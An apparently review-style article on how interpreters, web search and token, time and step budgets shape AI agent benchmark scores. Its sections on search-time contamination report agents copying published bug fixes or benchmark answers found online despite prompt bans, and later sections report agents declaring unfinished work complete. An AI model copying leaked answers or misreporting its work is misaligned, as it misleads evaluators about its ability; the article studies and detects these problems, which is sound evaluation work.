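An interpreter also gives feedback, because the model can run a program, see what went wrong and try again. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tests how well agents use this feedback. It reports results for six agents on 80 simple exercises, such as sorting a list, in each of four deliberately strange languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has eight single-character commands and no variables. Models solve nearly all of the same exercises in Python, so the difficulty comes from the language.

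The agents could run programs any number of times and had three chances to pass a set of hidden tests. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 79 exercises, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 4.

Sharma and colleagues then limited the number of test runs per exercise to 3, 5, 15 or 30. Opus did better each time the limit rose, both in Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck. Haiku stayed near the bottom in both languages at every limit, so the gap between Opus and Haiku widened as more runs were allowed.

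The best agents got more from their runs because they wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, then corrected the Python when a test failed. In one exercise, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, the number of exercises solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The generator kept track of memory positions and number formats that the agents otherwise had to remember while editing raw symbols.

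### When running code changes little

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that banning agents from running project code made almost no difference when they fixed bugs in ordinary Python projects, even though running code seems essential to that task. The study used 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. In one condition, agents could run anything. In another, the instructions told them not to run tests or project scripts, and the software that the projects depend on was missing. Simple Python commands still worked, so these agents could do calculations in Python but could not run the project.

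For Claude Code and Codex, success rates with and without running code differed by 1.25 points, which was not statistically significant. In one comparison, Claude Code fixed 64% of the bugs when it was allowed to run code and 63% when it was not, and the ban cut its token use by 56%. With 100 tasks in each comparison, the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of a few points, but it rules out a drop close to the 50 points GPT-5 lost on the cube.

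The contrast probably comes from the tasks. Many of these bugs needed little computation to get from an idea to a fix; the two commercial agents finished 54% to 66% of their attempts with a single edit. The feedback was also poor, since in at least 81% of their failures the fix passed the tests the agent had chosen to run and then failed the official ones. An agent that misunderstands a bug will often write a test with the same misunderstanding, whereas a program that turns a cube can check with certainty whether the cube is solved.

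In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tried the opposite restriction. They took away Claude Code's and Codex's usual tools for reading, searching and editing files, and left a single tool that runs Python and shell commands. The agents had to write a program even to change one line of a file. Their success rates stayed within three points of those with the usual tools, both on bug fixes and on computational tasks, but Claude Code's computational tasks cost about a quarter less than with its cheapest alternative set of tools.

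These agents, then, seem to have little trouble turning an intention into code. That supports the argument for removing limits, which holds only if the compared models are about equally good with their tools. Opus and DeepSeek did not meet that condition on MathConstraint, where a 3-point gap became 36 points. The condition has to be checked for the particular models and tasks, because an earlier result for strong agents on familiar Python projects does not show that it holds for others.

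### Is writing the right program a form of reasoning?

A gap that appears only with an interpreter may still be a gap in reasoning, depending on what the program does. Pati and colleagues say that their test with tools measures a different capability from the one without, which is turning conditions stated in ordinary language into a working program. This takes understanding, since a model that misreads a condition will give the solver the wrong problem. But once the conditions are right, the solver does the search that made the problem hard. A success therefore shows that the model understood the question, but is little evidence that it could have solved the problem without the solver.

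Programs that search without a solver can contain more of the model's own thought. On the cube, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tried even more turns than GPT-5, about 47,000 times the minimum on average, but solved only 20% of the easy cubes, while GPT-5 solved 75%. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to search in an orderly way, going one level deeper at a time and backing out of dead ends, while weaker models tried sequences with little guidance. Both models had the same interpreter and relied on brute force, so much of the difference must come from how they designed the search. It seems fair to call that design work reasoning, though it is reasoning about programs rather than cubes.

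In the clearest test, from their study of esoteric programming languages, Sharma and colleagues gave the weaker agents written advice, based on Opus's successful attempts, to write a generator, build reusable parts and test them before submitting. Sonnet still solved 12 Brainfuck exercises. When the researchers then gave it a small Python library for building generators, which contained no solved exercises, Sonnet solved 64, the same number Opus had solved without help.

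The approach and its implementation are hard to separate here, because a vague plan to "write a generator" is only a small part of an approach that works. The library also contained answers to questions that the advice had left open, such as how to lay out memory and how to do decimal arithmetic on single bytes. When a human programmer answers such questions, we usually call it problem-solving. It is therefore unclear whether Sonnet had the right approach and lacked only the implementation, which would mean that the 52-exercise gap between the two models was not about reasoning.

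The experiment still helps locate the gap in each model's ability. Sonnet could use the parts in the library but could not make them itself. Haiku went from 4 exercises to only 7 with the same library, so it had trouble even combining finished parts. The original scores, 12 for Sonnet and 4 for Haiku, had made the two models look almost equally weak.

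## How web search changes what a test measures

The same search query can return quite different pages in different harnesses, whereas a Python program gives much the same output in any of them. The search results depend on which company runs the search, how it ranks pages and how the harness prepares them for the model. Sometimes the answer to the test question is on the web. A score with search can therefore reflect the model's reasoning, its memory, the quality of the search engine or a copied answer.

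### From query to context

Anthropic has published a recipe for reproducing its search scores, *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026). One of its demonstration questions is which of the chief executives of the four largest US banks had held the job longest in early 2024. An agent might start by searching for a list of the largest banks. The search provider checks the query against its index, a database of pages it has collected in advance, so no query will find a page that the provider never collected.

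A ranking method then picks the best matches. Keyword methods such as BM25 favor pages that share words with the query, especially rare words. Embedding methods turn the query and each page into lists of numbers and pick the pages whose lists are closest to the query's, so a query about "chief executives" can match a page that mentions only "CEOs". The provider returns perhaps five or ten results, each with a title, an address and a short extract called a snippet. The model can answer from the snippets, search again or open a page. If it opens one, the harness downloads the page, extracts the readable text, cuts it if it is too long and adds it to the context.

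Two harnesses that both offer "web search" can differ at every step. Some pages won't download. When Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a search benchmark, they dropped 137 questions for which they could not retrieve every page listed as evidence. The model that listed the pages had invented some of the missing pages' addresses, and other pages were hard to scrape.

Scores also depend on how much of each document a model can read. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues showed models only the first 512 tokens of each search result. For about one question in seven, no document that contained the answer had it in those first 512 tokens. When they added a tool for reading whole documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B's rose only from 10.4% to 11.7% because it seldom used the tool. The gap between the two models grew from 25 to about 32 percentage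 points.

Anthropic's recipe avoids most such cuts. It allows up to a million tokens per page, and its tool definitions don't block any websites. The model writes Python that runs the searches, opens the pages and prints what seems useful. It cannot call the search tool directly, and only the printed text enters the context. Li explains that one question can require more than 50 page downloads, which would otherwise fill the context. This makes the search test partly a programming test, because the model won't see a relevant passage unless its program prints it.

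Li says outside evaluators often get lower scores for Claude because they configure the harness differently. That is plausible, but the recipe gives no scores with individual settings switched off. The recipe also covers summarizing long histories and a rate limit that can make searches fail without stopping the run, so code filtering is only one possible cause of the lower scores.

### One model, two search engines

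BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find. Chen and colleagues kept 830 of them and replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The collection contains the evidence for each question and many documents that look relevant but are not. This let them change the ranking method while holding the model and documents fixed. The table compares BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model.

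| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embeddings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14 points |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 21 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 21 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 7 points |

The better search engine more than doubled the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. It also changed the ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Opus 4 by 3.5 points with BM25 but lost by 7.5 with embeddings. Anyone who tested these two models with only one of the search engines could have wrongly concluded that the same model would win with the other engine.

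The researchers also put all the supporting documents in the prompt, so the models didn't have to search. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. The gap between them was 10 points, compared with 25 when they had to search with embeddings. Most of the difference between the models disappeared without the search, as it did with the ready-made solver for the Rubik's cube.

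Besides the search engine, a model's own choices strongly affect what it finds. With the same embedding search, GPT-5 retrieved 79% of the evidence documents, using about 22 searches per question, while GPT-4.1 retrieved 37%, using about 9.

Results from 2026 suggest that the kind of search matters more than the particular product. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, agents answering questions about software projects passed 65.2% of the time with semantic search and 46.2% with what the paper calls deep agentic search. Semantic search did better for every model, but by very different margins. On an effect-size scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation), its advantage was about 0.14 for two Gemini 2.5 models and 0.76 for Gemini 3 Flash.

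Changing the embedding model had much less effect. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) compared six embedding models in an otherwise fixed system, and accuracy stayed between 34.6% and 38.0%. Better retrieval also doesn't always produce better answers. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), raising the number of results per search from 5 to 20 increased the share of key documents that agents retrieved by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only half a point, with a 95% interval from −5 to 6. The agents opened the key documents no more often than before.

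An agent can also score about the same with different commercial search services even when some return more useful evidence than others. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions with each of three services. It answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. But Brave's search results contained enough evidence to answer 30 of the questions before the agent opened a page, compared with 16 for each of the others. Brave also supplied far more text, which may explain part of this difference.

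Together, the three runs answered 44 questions correctly. Selvam and Ghosh treat the 18 extra questions as room for improvement, but they ran each service only once. Three runs with the same service would probably also cover more than 26 questions, so the figure doesn't show how much the services complement each other. The sample is also too small to establish that the services are equally good. The interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily extends 9 questions in either direction.

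### Whether more searches help

If some models search too little, a test could allow or require more searches. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined this with grade-school arithmetic problems. It removed the facts from each problem and scattered them across a database of 32,315 short documents, so an agent might have to find receipts to work out how much someone spent. The arithmetic was easy: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had solved every problem in the set when it had the documents.

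Even so, GPT-5 solved only 67% of the problems and Llama 4 Scout 13%. The models that searched more usually scored higher. GPT-5 averaged 10 searches or page turns per problem, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3 and scored 38%. The researchers then told three weaker models to keep searching whenever they tried to stop. Their accuracy rose only slightly, whereas GPT-5 benefited much more from additional rounds.

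To find out what the better models did differently, Zhu and colleagues sorted the documents into 250 topics and recorded which topic each search was closest to. Models that returned to earlier topics tended to be more accurate. Adding a tool that encouraged this usually helped, but telling the model to think more worked about as well for two of the four models tested. Returning to a topic may therefore be a sign that the model has identified a missing fact, rather than a useful habit in itself.

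*SAGE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about searches for scientific literature. The stronger agents did better with fewer, better-aimed searches, and the number of searches was not the main driver of accuracy. A generous search allowance therefore removes a limit but doesn't make models equally good at searching. Deciding what is still missing and where to look for it seems closer to reasoning than to implementation, so evaluators may want a score to include this skill, but probably not the 14 points that GPT-5 gained from a different ranking method.

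### Searching for what the model already knows

A model can also do well on a search test without finding much. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models on the original BrowseComp without any tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% from memory and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek, bringing them to about 73% and 70%. Their final scores are only 3 points apart, although far more of DeepSeek's score came from searching.

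In another experiment, the researchers left the search tool on but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. The researchers conclude that agents often use search to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when they find no support. More than half of the queries started from ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. But the remaining documents included many chosen to mislead, so the drop may be larger than it would be when an ordinary search finds nothing.

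The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model scored above 2% from memory, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort on both tests, which suggests that the new questions are not simply harder. Models' rankings on BrowseComp did not reliably predict their rankings on the new questions.

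### Answers found online

An agent with web search can look up a test's answers as well as recall them from memory. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues use the term "search-time contamination" for cases where a search returns a page with both the test question and its answer, and the agent copies the answer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found eight such cases on AssistantBench, a test of everyday web tasks. Some agents found the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and others in a research paper.

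Web search is especially likely to expose the answers to coding tests, because many use real bugs whose fixes are already published. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such bugs. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). In 310 of those 312 attempts, the agent then edited a file. Claude models retrieved the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts.

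Of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved the fix, 96% passed. Of those that never used the network, 71% passed (the retrieval rate was also 71%). The 25-point difference may overstate or understate the effect of copying, because agents may have looked up fixes for different kinds of bugs from those they solved alone. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from these runs. They also blocked web access at the network level instead of relying on a ban in the prompt, so enforcement no longer depended on the agent following instructions.

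A small extension of the earlier formula shows how copying distorts a comparison. Let $L$ be the share of problems on which an agent finds and copies the answer. If copying always works and leaks are equally common on easy and hard problems, the score becomes

$$S = L + (1-L)\,R\,I,$$

where $R \times I$ is still the chance of solving a problem honestly. Suppose model A solves 60% of problems and never copies, while model B solves 50% and copies on 30%. A scores 60% and B scores $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 65\%$, so the weaker model wins. If both copied at the same rate, the order would survive but the gap would shrink.

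When an agent copies an existing fix from the web, it does not have to understand the bug, so that part of its score does not measure reasoning. It doesn't measure harness quality either, because a harness that can reach GitHub loses its advantage on a bug nobody has fixed yet. Using an existing fix is sensible for a programmer at work, but the resulting score is not evidence of how well the agent handles bugs that have no published fix.

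### How logs reveal copying

An agent gets the same pass mark whether it wrote the fix or downloaded it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should examine the full record of each attempt: the instructions, the model's messages and tool calls, what the tools returned, and how the grader reached its decision. Liu and Han searched the tool calls for requests to GitHub that would return the fix, such as a request for the code change itself. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read 1,634 logs and flag shortcuts, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. Those checks can catch false alarms but not shortcuts the model missed, so there may have been more than eight.

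Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that checking web addresses alone can mislead. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, a search agent, on six medical benchmarks and distinguished three kinds of leak. In the first, the search results merely include a suspicious address, such as that of a page hosting the dataset. In the second, the agent opens a page that contains the question but not the answer, and in the third, the most serious, the page contains both. They matched addresses against known patterns, measured how much of each question's wording appeared on the page, and used a language model to judge whether the page also revealed the answer.

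Suspicious web addresses were a poor sign of copying, since questions with one had higher accuracy on four benchmarks but lower accuracy on two. Exposed answers had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time before an answer was exposed and 79% of the time on the next turn.

The agent found answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, but leaving those out would lower its score only from 87% to about 85%, because it did well on the rest too. Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. This figure matches the gap between accuracy on all the questions and accuracy on those without a suspicious address. But the agent found an exposed answer for only three of the 149, which could add 2 points at most. The rest of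 the gap may reflect differences between the questions.

Leaks also depend on the search service. On 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical board exams, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answer for 60 questions, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu Deep Research for none. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so the leaks added little to a score already near the maximum. Valyu seems to search a narrower set of sources, including the medical database PubMed. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Valyu's leak rate was 78%.

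### What blocking the web costs

Valyu's results show that a blocklist, which stops agents from opening certain websites, may protect one benchmark but do nothing for another. No list fully covers the forums and study sites where copies of exam questions appear. Blocking all of GitHub or Hugging Face would also block documentation that an agent could legitimately use.

Cutting off the web altogether is more reliable but changes the task. Liu and Han dropped eight SWE-bench tasks because their tests call a public web service. The search tools in OpenCode, one of their harnesses, failed offline because they download a program on first use, so Liu and Han installed it in advance. More importantly, an offline agent can't look up documentation or read discussions of similar bugs, as a programmer would. Answers can also leak offline. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found future versions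 of the code in a project's version history.

A fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus still tests search, but it lacks the scale and disorder of the live web. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of scale by enlarging their collection to 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with embeddings fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, though embeddings still beat BM25. They ran this test on only two weak models, which rarely searched more than twice per question, so the result is weak evidence about agents that search 20 times. Later researchers have used larger collections, and *CORE* (2026) includes a related test of search over about 6 million Wikipedia articles.

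If a test's questions are unpublished, agents can use the live web with less risk of finding an answer key. TheoPhysEval used unpublished questions, and most of the agents tested scored about the same with and without search. But the questions have to stay private, which makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Basing questions on recent facts protects a test only temporarily, because later models may learn those facts in training.

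## Token, time and step limits

Every search and program run uses tokens and time, so an agent needs enough of both to make good use of its tools. Designers sometimes describe their budget as unlimited, but this usually means they removed one limit and left several others. TheoPhysEval had no token cap, for example, yet Opus failed one problem because it kept reaching the maximum length of a single reply.

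McFadyen and colleagues gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt in their main tests. A model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and the harness compacted the history whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the harness ended the attempt if three in a row were equivalent. Each call could last up to 90 minutes, and the researchers reran any attempt that reached this limit.

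Other tests limit steps, time or money. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 tasks on copies of everyday web applications, allows an agent at most 50 browser actions per task. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) gave coding agents 20 minutes per run on a private set of tasks. One configuration also had a $4 spending cap, which rose to $8 after agents reached it during a rehearsal.

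Removing one limit may have little effect if the agent soon reaches another. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the usual limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, stops an agent after about 7.3 million tokens. An agent working at that pace would gain nothing from a cap of 30 million tokens unless it also got more time.

### Looking for a plateau

An evaluator can check whether a token cap lowers a score by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. The score at a million tokens, for example, counts any attempt still unfinished at that point as a failure. If the curve flattens well before the cap, the cap probably cut off few attempts that were about to succeed. If the curve is still rising at the cap, a larger budget might produce a higher score.

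Pati and colleagues replayed their recorded attempts in the same way, with rounds instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues add a measure of how fast the curve is rising at the cap. If $S(t)$ is the average score at a budget of $t$ tokens, then

$$g = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 counts as a plateau. The second half of the budget doubles the tokens used, and $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.3, so a score on a plateau rises by less than about 0.3 points over that half.

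That rule is strict for small tests. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success adds 0.2 points, so two late successes are enough to stop a curve from counting as a plateau. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so one late success adds 1.7 points, and a single lucky attempt could make a curve look as if it were still rising.

A flat curve can also mislead. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on turns or time may have stopped the agents before they could use their tokens. The safest check is to raise the budget and run the test again.

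### METR's fourfold budget

METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, did this in February 2026. It summarizes an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not by how long the agent works. An agent with a time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people four hours.

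To estimate the horizon, evaluators fit a curve to an agent's results on tasks of many lengths. In a simple version, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Some evaluators report an 80% horizon instead, which is shorter. With $\beta = 1$, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

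METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task. Opus's score in Claude Code didn't clearly level off as token use increased, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that the budget probably wasn't a large factor.

The token cap was not limiting the score, at least for this model and these tasks, even though the curve was still rising near the cap. It may have risen there because the harness showed the agent how many tokens it had left. An agent that paces itself to fit its budget will finish some tasks close to the cap even if it could have finished them sooner.

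### When larger budgets help

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the usual budget for each benchmark with scores at a larger one. Where the usual budgets cover a range, the table gives the highest. The gains are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
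| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The measured gain from a larger token budget depends heavily on the starting budget. *More compute, more capability*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The table shows almost no gain on the same tests because it starts from budgets that already capture most of the improvement.

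Some of the gains also come from extra guesses. An attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, and an agent with more tokens can submit more answers. In one version of the test, the harness also reported to the agent whether each answer was right. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

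Larger budgets have helped most clearly in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes the overall pattern as a straight line when the token budget is on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens helps about as much as going from 1 to 2 million.

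This is probably because tasks differ in length. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's. A small budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and each increase allows agents to complete longer ones. A small budget also shortens the measured time horizon. On AISI's cyber tasks, a budget 20 times larger made the best models' estimated horizon about seven times longer.

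METR did not see a similar pattern when it raised Opus's token budget, but it started from 8 million tokens and used different tasks. AISI notes that METR's results may mean the pattern does not hold for all software work.

Raising a token limit can also widen the gap between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models leveled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, partly contradicts this, finding that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. In either case, a small budget can understate the gap between an older model and a newer one.

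### Correct work that the clock interrupts

A time limit can stop an agent after it has solved the problem but before it has finished. In Arjmandi's tests, the harness cancelled 81 runs at the 20-minute limit, and 22 of them already contained a code change that passed the hidden tests. The grader scored the code as it stood when each run stopped, so all 22 counted as successes.

Arjmandi's original plan would have counted every timeout as a failure. That would have changed 22 of the study's 792 graded runs from passes to failures and lowered the overall score by nearly 3 points. Whether the time limit affected the result of those 22 runs therefore depends on the marking rule. Its effect on the other 59 runs that timed out is unknown, because nobody let them continue.

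Agents often keep working after they have a solution. *Termination Lag* (2026) shows when this happens by saving a coding agent's code after every step and grading each version once the run is over, so the grades can't influence what the agent does.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) studies what an agent does after its own tests pass. With Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a small harness, one of the model's own tests passed in 60% of runs. The model then ran another 18 commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in at least 80% of those runs it submitted the code it already had when the test passed. Some of this checking is sensible, since an agent's own test may be wrong. For three other models, one of their own tests passed in at most 6% of runs, so a rule that stops an agent at that point would rarely apply to them.

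The point at which a run counts as a success also affects the plateau test. METR counts a run as a failure until the agent has finished, whereas McFadyen and colleagues give credit from the first correct submission. If an agent checks its work at length, METR's method records each success later, so the same cap will look more restrictive.

### Agents that stop with time to spare

Many failures happen well before the agent reaches a limit. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested agents on 69 long software projects. Each project had 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading a programming language interpreter from one version to the next, and each step built on the agent's own earlier code. The agents had two to four hours per step, and only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit.

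Models varied around that average. Qwen 3.8 Max came close to the limit in 39% of its failed steps and MiMo 2.6 Pro in 24%. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used only 24% to 37% of the time available. More time might therefore raise Qwen's score without affecting most of the others, which would change the gaps between them.

Most agents stopped because they thought they were done. In 52% of failed steps, the agent said in its final report that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, the agent listed failing tests or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, built a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test. It mishandled floats, a layout feature covered by only two public tests but 22 hidden ones.

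Zeng and colleagues say they cannot tell from their runs whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom used up the budget they had. To find out, an evaluator would have to make the agents keep working, perhaps by giving them better tests.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The study tested nine models on 88 puzzles in which an agent must work out a hidden string from a compiled program without its source code. On the hard puzzles, agents usually recovered the program's structure but failed to understand what the program did. Extra budget, encouragement to persist and more reasoning effort fixed few of these failures, which the researchers attribute to "a competence limit rather than a resource limit".

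This is close to what the argument for removing limits predicts, since most of the failures remained when agents had more resources, and those failures involved understanding. However, all the agents ran in the same harness, in which one model plans and others carry out the steps. A model that understands programs well but works poorly in that harness would also appear to lack competence. Larger budgets helped a great deal on AISI's cyber tasks, which used a simpler harness and covered more than this kind of puzzle.

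### Spending a budget well

Some agents have enough tokens to do a job but use them badly. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to process millions of items, for example by judging whether products matched a shopper's search. Asking a language model about every item would cost far too much, so the agents had to write a program or train a small model that could do the work cheaply.

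Each agent had 10 hours and 5 million tokens. The researchers weighted the tokens roughly by their cost:

$$\text{tokens charged} = t_{\text{new input}} + \tfrac{1}{10}\,t_{\text{cached input}} + 2\,t_{\text{output}}.$$

Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier call. Agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and their instructions included a warning that the harness would stop them when the budget ran out.

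Ten models each attempted three tasks twice. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs for using up their tokens, and 8 of those had not delivered the required output. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it needed to monitor the budget. It then started a script that sent thousands of requests to a language model, and soon ran out of tokens.

The researchers repeated the 21 runs without the forced stop, and some scores rose greatly. On a task of detecting AI-written text, Opus 5's average rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. But after the new runs replaced the old ones, 47 of the 60 still scored clearly below the same model's score when it answered items one at a time, compared with 48 before. Some of the individual changes may be due to chance, because each repeat was a fresh run.

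Other agents failed with nearly all their tokens unused. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of millions of items and got back the first 49 lines, with a warning that the output was incomplete. It treated these as the only items, answered them and reported the task as finished, with about 4.95 million tokens left.

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested budgeting more directly by giving models six problems and one shared budget. They had already tested every model on each problem alone, with budgets of different sizes. They used those results to work out what each model would have scored with the best possible division of the shared budget, and compared that with its actual score. The best division scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

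That standard is too demanding for a model seeing the problems for the first time, because the researchers already knew which ones it could solve and how much of the budget each would use. A simpler comparison split the budget equally among the six problems. With a fairly loose budget and no tools, the equal split beat the model's own allocation for three of six models. The comparison is still generous to the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any earlier successful attempt would have fitted within that problem's share.

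These failures belong in the score of a test meant to measure how well an agent works under a budget, but they obscure whether the model can solve the problem at all. With a very large budget, an agent no longer has to divide its resources carefully, but it still has to judge when the work is finished.

More reasoning at each step doesn't always help either. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. This is weak evidence that more reasoning hurts, because about half the comparisons would come out that way by chance if the setting made no difference. The models were also from 2025, and the high setting allowed Claude models only 4,096 reasoning tokens, a quarter of what McFadyen and colleagues later allowed per call.

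### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal time

How to compare two agents fairly depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know the most each agent can do should raise both token budgets until both scores level off, even if one agent needs far more tokens. A customer with a fixed amount to spend needs to compare them at equal cost, and one with a deadline needs to compare them at equal time.

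When the curves don't level off, comparing models at a single budget can be misleading. Suppose model A scores 50% with 1 million tokens and gains 2 points with each doubling, while model B starts at 44% and gains 4. A leads by 6 points at 1 million tokens, the two tie at 8 million, and B leads by 6 at 64 million. Scores at a range of matched budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, would show where the curves cross.

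Agents with the same step limit can use different amounts of resources. On WebArena-Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code both scored 62.3% with a limit of 50 actions, but the recorded cost for the 300 tasks was $166 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $386 for Claude Opus 5.5. Kerboua and colleagues point out that agents with the same step limit differ in how many tokens they use, how often they look at the page and how long they take.

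Giving agents equal token limits also ignores differences in price per token. Kapoor and colleagues identified the agents that no other agent beat on both accuracy and resource use. Claude Opus 4.1 qualified on three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars. Because prices can change quickly, a comparison at equal cost can go out of date even if the models stay the same. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release.

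Wang, Ma and colleagues set each budget at 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. This makes the limits similarly tight relative to each model's normal use. But a model that normally wastes tokens gets a larger budget than an efficient one, so the method suits a study of budgeting better than a ranking of models.

AISI also describes cost per success, a measure from the security company Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. The figure is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that fail anyway. AISI suggests using the budget at which cost per success is lowest. That budget suits questions about what a task costs, but it could hide some of what a model can do. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget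 rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

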